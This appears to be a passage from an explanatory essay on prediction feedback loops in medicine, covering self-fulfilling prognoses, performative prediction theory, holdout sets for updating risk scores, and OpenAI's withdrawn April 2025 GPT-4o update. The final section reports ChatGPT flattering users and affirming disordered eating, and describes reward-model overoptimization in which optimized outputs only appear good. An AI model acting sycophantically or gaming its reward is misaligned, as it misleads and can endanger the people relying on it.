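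*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9 percent survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival, so these patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0 percent. If ECMO later improved enough to save some patients like them, the hospital would not find out.

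*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the invented hospital, this would keep the model from learning the 25 percent figure, but it would leave almost no recent data on the second group. The suggestion would work better if some doctors had treated their patients despite the prediction.

### When a rising AUC means harm

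Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such results do not depend on specially chosen numbers. They consider a model that divides patients into two groups whose relative sizes stay the same. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cutoff. The researchers call the model harmful if either group fares worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises.

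Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with good prospects, the other patients no longer get the treatment. If it was helping them, their outcomes get worse and the AUC rises.

In the researchers' example, a cancer centre wants to reduce radiotherapy in patients near the end of life, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now gives radiotherapy to patients who don't benefit and withholds it from those who would.

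A rising AUC can also be good news. Its meaning depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

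The bottom row describes the most familiar use of a risk score, in which doctors start treating people at high risk. If the treatment works, those people's outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might then abandon a model that was saving lives.

In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, some harmful models' AUCs rose by more than 0.1. A high AUC on historical records does not rule out harm under a new treatment policy, because those records only show how patients fared under the old one. Yet according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI after approval deals mainly with predictive performance.

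### Why a useful model loses its calibration

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed average outcomes in either group. Calibration at both times means that each group's survival rate equals the same prediction before and after, so the rate has not changed. Either the group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on its average survival. In the invented hospital, the model could have stayed calibrated only if 40 percent of the second group had survived without treatment.

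The theorem is about averages, so a change that saved some patients in a group and killed equally many would leave the model calibrated. The proof also assumes two groups and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, whereas doctors already vary treatment from patient to patient.

A good model should therefore lose its calibration once doctors act on its warnings. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict readmission to hospital, where a warning can lead to care that prevents it, with models that predict death, where a warning can lead doctors to withdraw treatment.

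If a model's predictions are no longer calibrated, something has changed, but this doesn't show whether the model caused the change or whether patients benefited. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which only some clinicians, chosen at random, can see the predictions.

### Stable models and optimal models

The invented hospital is an example of performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the data it is about. It is the statistical counterpart of Merton's prophecy, though it also includes predictions that defeat themselves. A 2020 paper called *Performative Prediction* gave the subject its mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model, D(θ) for the data that appear once people use that model, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. A model S is stable if

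Risk(S, D(S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(S)) for every model θ

and a model O is optimal if

Risk(O, D(O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces. Finding an optimal model requires judging every model on the data that it would itself produce. The hospital's retrained model predicts 25 percent, and it is stable because no other prediction fits the resulting data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers in their survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, because the data these models produce never give a reason to replace them.

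Repeated retraining selects the model that performs best on the latest data. It stops when that model is the one already in use, which is the definition of stability. It never collects data on how people would have fared under untried models, so it can miss the optimal one.

Suppose a new treatment raises some patients' survival from 45 to 90 percent, and doctors again treat only patients with a predicted survival of at least 50 percent. A model trained on records from before the treatment existed predicts 45 percent for these patients, so none of them get the treatment and 45 percent survive. Retraining on the new records produces the same prediction. The model's average squared error is about 0.25. A model that predicted 90 percent would lead doctors to treat these patients, 90 percent would survive, and the error would be only 0.09. This second model is optimal, but the data from untreated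 patients give no reason to try it.

Retraining can even lead from the best model to the worst. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with an artificial example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In one version, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, using it produces data z = 0.75θ, and its error is 1 − θz + θ²/2. At θ = 1 the error is 0.75, the lowest possible. On the data from that model, θ = 0.75 would have an error of 0.72, so retraining selects it. But using the new model changes the data, and its actual error is 0.86. Each further round also selects a model with a lower error on the existing data but a higher error once it is used, until θ approaches 0 and the error approaches 1, the highest possible.

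When predictions only weakly influence the data, stable models can be close to optimal, but "optimal" here means having the smallest prediction error, not being best for patients. In the first invented hospital, the second group gets the treatment only if the model predicts at least 50 percent survival. Since 40 percent of treated patients survive, the most accurate prediction that gets them treated is 50 percent, with an average squared error of 0.25. A prediction of 25 percent leaves them untreated and has an error of only 0.19. The optimal model is therefore the one under which more patients die, because their outcomes are easier to predict without treatment.

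Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to learning. On data from treated patients, a prediction of 25 percent has a larger error than one of 40 percent (0.26 against 0.24). The 25 percent prediction becomes the better one only after the hospital has acted on it. A hospital that wants its patients to live has to measure survival separately, because even a perfect solution to the prediction problem can be bad for them.

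### What the 2026 results on stability solve

The early theorems guaranteed that retraining would reach a stable model, but only if small changes in the model caused small changes in the data. A treatment cutoff at 50 percent breaks this condition, because a patient whose prediction falls from 51 to 49 percent loses the treatment. There may then be no stable model. In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever.

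Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. In the alternating example, predicting 0.5 or 0.51 with equal probability is nearly stable. Farina and Perdomo prove that many standard learning methods produce stable mixtures, however people respond to the predictions.

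Those methods may require a great many model deployments, which are expensive. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the same researchers reduce the number to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable settings in a model and ε is the tolerated departure from stability. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the formula gives about 90 deployments for a model with 20 settings and a tolerance of 0.01, and far more for models with thousands of settings. They suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen deployments a year.

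The method also requires a convex measure of error, roughly one with a single valley. It finds stable models rather than optimal ones, and Farina and Perdomo say that methods for finding optimal models remain scarce and need strong assumptions about how people respond. Reaching stability faster would not have helped the invented hospital, whose model was stable after one retraining. It might even have done harm, because the mismatch between 40 and 25 percent was the only sign of a problem in the model's own scores, and it disappeared once the model was stable.

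*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes on its merits, but the platform displays it more prominently the longer it expects them to watch, which adds half the predicted time to the actual time. If the first prediction is 0, retraining gives 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. Each change is half the one before, so an analyst can work out from the first three predictions that the platform's influence is one half, and from that recover the original 10 minutes. If the influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle, penalizing large predictions can still make them settle on a multiple of the original time.

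On this account, the history of retraining preserves the evidence that a single round of data lacks. But Hardt's formula assumes that the model's influence is proportional to its prediction, which is not true of a cutoff. The hospital's successive predictions for the second group are 40, 25 and 25 percent, so the formula would put the model's influence at zero and the patients' natural survival rate at 25 percent. Hardt also shows that the calculation can fail if conditions change between rounds for reasons other than the model.

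Missing outcomes are another problem. A bank, for example, does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can move a model in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable one. The paper proposes preparing for the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes. This keeps the result within a limited distance of the true stable model, but it requires someone to know that range.

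### Evidence from hospitals

The theorems prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or improves. They do not show that this has happened in a real hospital, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data. Doctors widely use calculators to predict whether extremely premature babies will survive, but *Delivery Room Care for Premature Infants* notes a lack of systematic research on how using them affects outcomes. The best field evidence concerns doctors' own prognoses.

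Many patients remain in a coma after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and most of those who die do so after doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if such a prognosis is wrong, nobody can discover the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when a patient would have died anyway. Hospital records show a death after withdrawal in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell them apart.

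In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 such patients at one American centre. Most had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the others of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64 percent of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more.

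This finding is modest. The median estimate was below 1 percent. At least one expert gave a chance of 10 percent or more in only 14 percent of cases, and all the experts who reviewed a case gave a figure that high for just 18 patients. However, the experts may have given lower estimates because they knew that the patients had died and because they had learned from records in which doctors withdrew treatment from similar patients.

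Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, observed the actual outcomes of 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. None of the 33 had shown two or more unfavourable signs in the first two weeks, such as missing reflexes together with a severely abnormal brain recording. A single sign was less reliable. Doctors had tested the reflexes of 29 of the 33 in the first week, and five had seemed to lack them.

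The rule was tested on at most 33 recoveries, so finding no errors is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 9 percent. The study also excluded 39 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn support early. These patients' signs were similar to, or worse than, those of patients who did badly. Goetze and colleagues take this as evidence that self-fulfilling prognoses are not the main explanation for their results. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* adds that nobody made an unexpected late recovery in another group, whose doctors continued life support despite a poor prognosis. Doctors who combine several tests and wait may therefore be making few fatal mistakes, but researchers could check this only because some patients stayed on life support.

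Care for babies born at 22 weeks of pregnancy, about 18 weeks early, provides stronger evidence that pessimism can lower survival. If a hospital treats 15 percent of these babies, and 63 percent of the treated babies but none of the untreated ones survive, overall survival is about 9 percent. Doctors who quote that figure to parents make treatment sound almost hopeless. *Trends in Overall Mortality, and Timing and Cause of Death* warns that statistics that include many untreated babies may mislead parents into forgoing treatment.

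Hospitals never agreed on a single policy for treating extremely premature babies. In one American research network, the rate of active treatment varied tenfold between centres, and consistently active care was associated with higher survival, according to *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants*. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* reports that in Sweden, survival at 22 weeks rose from 10 percent in 2004–07 to 39 percent in 2014–19 as doctors treated these babies more actively. In Japan, doctors resuscitated 85 percent of babies born at 22 weeks between 2018 and 2020, and 63 percent of those resuscitated survived.

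Better technology probably accounts for some of the Swedish rise, and hospitals that treat more babies may differ in other ways. Parents also care about more than survival. In the United States, only about 6 percent of babies born at 22 weeks survive without disability, so some parents may still choose comfort care. To decide, they need to know how treated babies fare, and doctors can tell them only because some hospitals treated babies whom others would have let die.

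## Leaving some patients unscored so that a risk score can be updated

Hospitals' disagreement about treating babies born at 22 weeks provided a comparison by chance. If hospitals all follow the same risk score, someone has to create a comparison deliberately, for example by leaving a random group of patients unscored.

Screening for pre-eclampsia shows why someone might want to leave some patients unscored. Pre-eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and endangers both mother and fetus. Aspirin makes it less likely but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't prescribe it to every pregnant woman. The ASPRE score helps them choose whom to treat by estimating a woman's risk from scans in early pregnancy. The relation between the scans and the risk drifts as the population changes, so the score's developers need to refit it to recent records from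 time to time.

### How refitting makes a dangerous trait look safe

*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately exaggerated example. Women with certain scan results have a 60 percent risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care, in which doctors already give some of them aspirin. Once a risk score flags these women, nearly all of them take aspirin, and only 2 percent develop the condition. Developers who refit the score to these records will conclude that the scan results are harmless. Doctors who would otherwise have prescribed aspirin then see a low score and don't prescribe it, and the risk rises to perhaps 70 percent, higher than it was without any score.

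If the developers refit the score again, they will find a risk of 70 percent. Doctors will go back to prescribing aspirin, the risk will fall to 2 percent, and the next refit will repeat the original mistake. Continual refitting will keep alternating between these two estimates, although every other refit responds to a real failure.

A better score makes the first mistake larger, because the more illness it prevents, the further the records depart from the risk that patients would face without it. Retraining may instead settle on a stable score, but that can also mislead doctors. Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent with full treatment. A stable score might put the risk at 30 percent, leading doctors to give partial treatment that results in a risk of 30 percent.

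### Refitting on patients without a score

The proposed remedy is a holdout, which *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) had mentioned briefly. Late in each period between updates, the health service picks some pregnant women at random and calculates no ASPRE score for them. Their doctors treat them by ordinary judgement and may still prescribe aspirin. The developers fit the new score to data from these women alone, and doctors use it for most women in the next period.

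Women who had a score but took no aspirin are a poor substitute for unscored patients, because the developers want to know the risk under ordinary care, which includes some aspirin. Doctors also notice things that aren't recorded in the database, so a woman who goes without aspirin despite a high score may have looked healthier to her doctor than her scan suggested. Women whose doctors choose not to use the score are more suitable, provided that both the women and the doctors are typical.

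Without a group of unscored patients, developers cannot determine from the data what the risk would be under ordinary care. If 2 percent of scored women with some trait develop pre-eclampsia, the trait may be harmless, or it may be dangerous and the treatment effective. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even if developers know exactly how a score's average benefit depends on its accuracy. Suppose the old score gives two equally large groups the same risk of 15 percent, while their true risks under ordinary care are 10 and 20 percent. If the two true risks were swapped, the score's average error and average benefit would be unchanged, so the developers could not tell which group was in more danger.

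### The cost of updating with and without a holdout

To compare ways of updating, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues count the cases of illness beyond those that would occur with a perfect score. They make these main assumptions:

- The risk under ordinary care drifts gradually and unpredictably.
- A score's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/n when developers fit it to n patients.
- A perfect score would reduce illness.
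- The extra illness from an imperfect score is proportional to its average squared error.
- Patients arrive at a steady average rate of N per unit of time.

Under these assumptions, the number of extra cases grows at least in proportion to the population size, N, if developers keep the old score or refit it to scored patients. If they leave a holdout group unscored, the number can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). In a population 1,000 times larger, there could be only about 100 times as many extra cases with a holdout, compared with at least about 1,000 times as many without one.

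To achieve the slower growth, developers have to update the score more often as the population N grows, roughly N^(1/3) times per unit of time, with about N^(1/3) patients in each holdout. This leaves about N^(2/3) patients unscored in total. Each score then has a squared error of about N^(−1/3), which adds up to another N^(2/3) across the population.

A health service that refits its score every five years, regardless of population size, will not get this result. Risk drifts between updates, so the extra cases grow in proportion to N whatever the developers do. A holdout still helps, because in a large population it leads to almost as few extra cases as an imaginary method that could observe patients under ordinary care without depriving anyone of a score. When the interval between updates is fixed, the best holdout size grows with the square root of N.

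The proofs describe what happens as populations become very large. If risk hardly drifts, keeping the old score is better. But even then, refitting it to scored patients does harm, because their records understate the risk they would face without a score.

### How many patients to leave out

A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate but deprives more people of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

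cost = k1 × n + k2(n) × (N − n)

where N is the number of patients and n the number in the holdout. The average cost of a patient without a score is k1, and k2(n) is the average cost of a patient whose score the developers fitted to n people. If cost means cases of illness, k1 and k2(n) are simply risks.

Suppose 10,000 patients have a 10 percent risk without a score (k1 = 0.10) and a risk of k2(n) = 0.05 + 2/n with a score based on n patients. Even a perfect score would leave a risk of 5 percent. A score based on 40 patients would be no better than none, since 0.05 + 2/40 = 0.10.

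| Patients in holdout | Risk with new score | Cases in holdout | Cases among scored patients | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 10 | 693 | 703 |
| 300 | 5.7% | 30 | 550 | 580 |
| 632 | 5.3% | 63 | 498 | 561 |
| 1,500 | 5.1% | 150 | 436 | 586 |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 500 | 252 | 752 |

Multiplying out the formula gives 0.05n + 2N/n plus terms that do not depend on n. This is lowest when n² = 40N, so for N = 10,000 the best holdout has about 632 patients. If N quadruples to 40,000, the best size doubles to about 1,265, and the share of patients without a score falls from 6.3 to 3.2 percent.

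It is safer to leave too many patients unscored than too few. Leaving 500 more than the best number unscored raises the total from 561 to 572 cases, but leaving 500 fewer raises it to 656.

A formula of this kind gives a single best size for the unscored group only if more data always improves the score, with diminishing returns, and care guided by a good enough score is better than ordinary care. The risk of unscored patients must also not depend on how many of them there are.

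### The estimate for pre-eclampsia

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the formula to a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year. With an update every five years, N is 400,000. They assumed that the 10 percent of women with the highest assessed risk would take aspirin. The best holdout had 12,684 women (90 percent confidence interval 10,811 to 14,556), or about 3 percent of N. They expected 2.354 percent of women in the holdout to develop pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034 percent of women with a score. That would mean about 41 additional cases in the holdout, out of 8,177 in the whole population over five years.

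They lacked the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of that curve, gave a best size of 13,313 with 8,164 cases, so the exact size matters little.

The difference in risk between the two groups is less certain. The two figures are based on different studies, in which about 2.7 and 2.5 percent of women developed pre-eclampsia. If both calculations used the lower rate, the difference would shrink from 0.32 to about 0.12 percentage points, and the holdout would contain about 15 additional cases instead of 41. Leaving a woman unscored would then add less risk, so the best holdout would be larger.

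### How a holdout can fail

Doctors who have used a score for years may remember which traits it flagged and treat unscored patients accordingly. In the exaggerated example, if they remembered the dangerous scan results for half of the unscored women, about 31 percent of those women would develop pre-eclampsia instead of 60 percent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this. If doctors permanently remember what the score taught them, 31 percent is the risk under ordinary care. But if they forget it once the score changes, the new score will be too low.

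To prevent this, a health service can have some doctors see only scored patients and others only unscored ones. It can also give the unscored group a mock score based on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients have the real one. This makes sense only if the mock score is about as good as ordinary care.

Patients without a score may also be affected by the scores of others. If doctors spend more time with the women the score flags, they may have less time for everyone else, including the holdout. The risk in the holdout would then be higher than it was before the score existed. The theory assumes this does not happen.

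Ordinary care can change as well. If a new guideline appears just after the developers have collected their data, the updated score will reflect care that doctors no longer give. The theorems assume gradual change, so they don't cover this case, although developers could reset the score using the next holdout. Over decades, doctors might also lose the skill to judge risk without a score, and the holdout would then measure care given by doctors who are out of practice.

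The holdout may also be too small, because the formula that sets its size minimizes the total number of cases and does not guarantee accuracy for any particular group. If a complication affects one pregnancy in 10,000, a holdout of 12,684 women has more than a one-in-four chance of containing no cases. Even for pre-eclampsia, a true difference of 0.32 percentage points between scored and unscored women would reach statistical significance only about two times in three. The developers might therefore have enough data to refit the score but not enough to show that it helps.

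### The ethics of withholding a score

The obvious objection to leaving patients unscored is that doctors should use whatever information would help the patient in front of them. The investigators who gave heart patients a placebo could answer that nobody knew whether the drugs saved lives. Developers of a risk score cannot give that answer. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that if a score has been shown to help, doctors are not uncertain about its value, and if it does not help, there is no reason to update it.

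Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout everyone eventually gets a less accurate score, so it can be unethical not to use one. Random selection strengthens this reply because, before the draw, each woman has the same small chance of going without a score and the same large chance of getting a more accurate one. If the holdout lowers average risk, she has reason to prefer a health service that uses it. For pre-eclampsia, being in the holdout would add about one in 300 to a woman's risk, or less if the difference has been overestimated.

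However, she would usually bear that risk without having agreed to it, and mainly for the benefit of women who become pregnant later. Asking for volunteers would respect her choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a score fitted to them could be wrong for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also consider leaving out whole hospitals or districts at random. Patients in the same place would then get the same care, but the quality of care would depend on where people live. They warn that leaving patients unscored without their consent could damage trust in the health system.

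Chislett and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about two real scores. SPARRA, Scotland's national score, estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners consider many things besides the score, and going without it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, so leaving some patients unscored could be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimates for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff who may need to act at once. Chislett and colleagues think that withholding these alerts would be wrong even with consent, because the patients are too vulnerable to consent freely.

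This leaves a gap where a holdout would be most useful, because the more patients lose by going without a score, the more they usually lose from an inaccurate one. In the theory, an absolute rule against leaving anyone unscored amounts to an infinite k1, and the health service has to accept a score further from the best possible.

### Scotland's admissions score and other alternatives

In 2024 Chislett and colleagues described holdouts, groups of patients left unscored, as not yet standard. Researchers can calculate how large a holdout should be with the free software package *OptHoldoutSize*, but Scotland updated SPARRA, its emergency admissions score, without a holdout. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 3 of SPARRA ran from 2013 to 2023 without an update. The researchers built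 version 4 from the 2013–18 records of about 4.8 million people, whose doctors could see version 3's scores throughout.

They knew that those records might understate risk, so they gave each person the higher of the old score and the refitted one. This reduces the danger of false reassurance but can leave scores too high. If better care has cut someone's risk from 40 to 20 percent, the score stays at 40. The score can also still be too low. If the risk someone would face without a score has risen from 40 to 50 percent, but treatment prompted by the score keeps the observed rate at 30, the rule again gives 40. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, some of whom worked on SPARRA, consider the rule satisfactory for one update but untenable if developers keep repeating it.

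Without a holdout, it is also harder to tell how much version 4 improved on version 3. Liley and colleagues compared the 50,000 people each version ranked as most at risk, and found that about 4,000 more of version 4's group were later admitted. But doctors who saw version 3's scores may have prevented some admissions among the people it flagged. If so, version 3 would look less accurate than it was. This could not distort the comparison in a group whose doctors had seen neither score.

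The Scottish data also suggest that a health service can sometimes go several years without updating its score, and so without needing a holdout. A test model trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant loss of performance over the following three years. But doctors were using version 3 throughout, so the test shows only that risk was stable under that score. The risk without it could have drifted unnoticed.

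Developers can instead try to record every treatment and model its effects. This is feasible when doctors respond to a high score only by prescribing aspirin, but much harder when they respond by seeing the patient more often or ordering tests sooner. A health service could also attach a fixed treatment to each score, so that everyone knows which treatment each score led to. But doctors would lose their discretion, and developers would see only one treatment for each kind of patient. In Britain, such a score would also fall under the rules for medical devices.

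More recent statistical work mostly has a different aim. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops ways to measure the uncertainty in a model as developers repeatedly retrain it on data it has influenced. These methods could help developers judge whether a change between updates is more than noise. But they describe risk while a score is in use, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin wants to know the patient's risk without aspirin.

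Some health services have temporarily left patients unscored to test a new score. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales of a score for emergency admissions, in which general practices began using the score at different times, in random order. The practices still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started. This design denies no one the score permanently, but once the last practice has started, no unscored patients remain for the next update.

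## The ChatGPT update that user ratings approved and OpenAI withdrew

A health service has to justify leaving patients without a risk score, but software companies routinely withhold changes from some users. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its product to a small group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. In April 2025 OpenAI ran such a test on an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. Four days later the company began to withdraw it, because ChatGPT had started flattering people and agreeing with almost anything.

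### How developers train a chatbot on approval

To make a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot read that many answers, so they compare a sample in pairs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.

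A reward model can mispredict what people would approve, and people can approve answers that are false or bad for them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm from mispredictions alone. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a small model (the proxy) and scored them with the large one (the gold score).

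The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy liked best. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. For this method, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. The table uses invented constants (α = 1, β = 0.25) and assumes that the proxy score is 1.2d.

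| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length even when the extra words no longer help.

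Developers can reduce the problem by collecting fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds an amount proportional to log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore raise the score by as much as going from two to four.

Later work has mostly confirmed and refined this pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that other researchers found the same rise and fall when training methods use no separate reward model, and that more cautious reward models soften the fall. They also found that if people have made M comparisons and K = d² is the amount of optimization, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.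 Developers who optimize beyond about log M therefore gain nothing and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 percent.

The gold score in these experiments is an independent measure that is correct by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and their new comparisons will contain the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

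### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. Sycophancy here means flattering people or agreeing with them whatever they say. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

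Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. The A/B test, which compared users' ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage, also seemed to favour the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Like Scott's physician with his eye for syphilis, they had noticed something they could not yet name. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

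About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24. The rollout finished the next day. By the weekend people were complaining of verbose and inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Some of the answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

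### Why the comparison failed and the correction was quick

The A/B test had an untouched group, unlike the hospital with the self-confirming prediction. The test failed because OpenAI judged both groups by user approval, which the new reward was designed to raise. The heart drug trial would have failed too if its investigators had counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths. A holdout shows how a change affects the measured outcome, so it helps only if people chose a good outcome to measure.

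OpenAI could have found the fault with the test it already had. Both versions were answering real users, so graders could have checked a sample of each version's answers for flattery. Some of the harm would still have been hard to detect, because a short test cannot measure how people fare after months of uncritical encouragement. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

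OpenAI could correct the update within days mainly because it still had a copy of the old model to restore, whereas a forester who regrets planting spruce has to wait decades for a different forest. It also helped that users remembered how ChatGPT had talked the week before and could complain in public, outside the company's own measures.

However, this quick correction addressed only the sudden part of the change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic, so some of the flattery had probably arrived earlier without prompting a withdrawal. In measurements from that summer, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5, the next main model, than with the most recent GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI had already withdrawn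 the April update by then, so a good deal of sycophancy remained in GPT-4o after the withdrawal.

### Whether the promised changes held

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
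- weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's clearest follow-through was GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. Continual correction predicts this kind of repair. But a score used in training is no longer an independent measure, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognizes.

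OpenAI then worked on a related problem, how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents an August update, covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of answers from one of the new models were acceptable, down from 96.7 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that live tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

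As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring live test than to a warning from another source. But this time it looked for bad responses in the live test instead of relying on user approval. It also published the discrepancy and promised to investigate it. The live result is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because conversations about self-harm are uncommon and a small test could miss an increase in bad responses.

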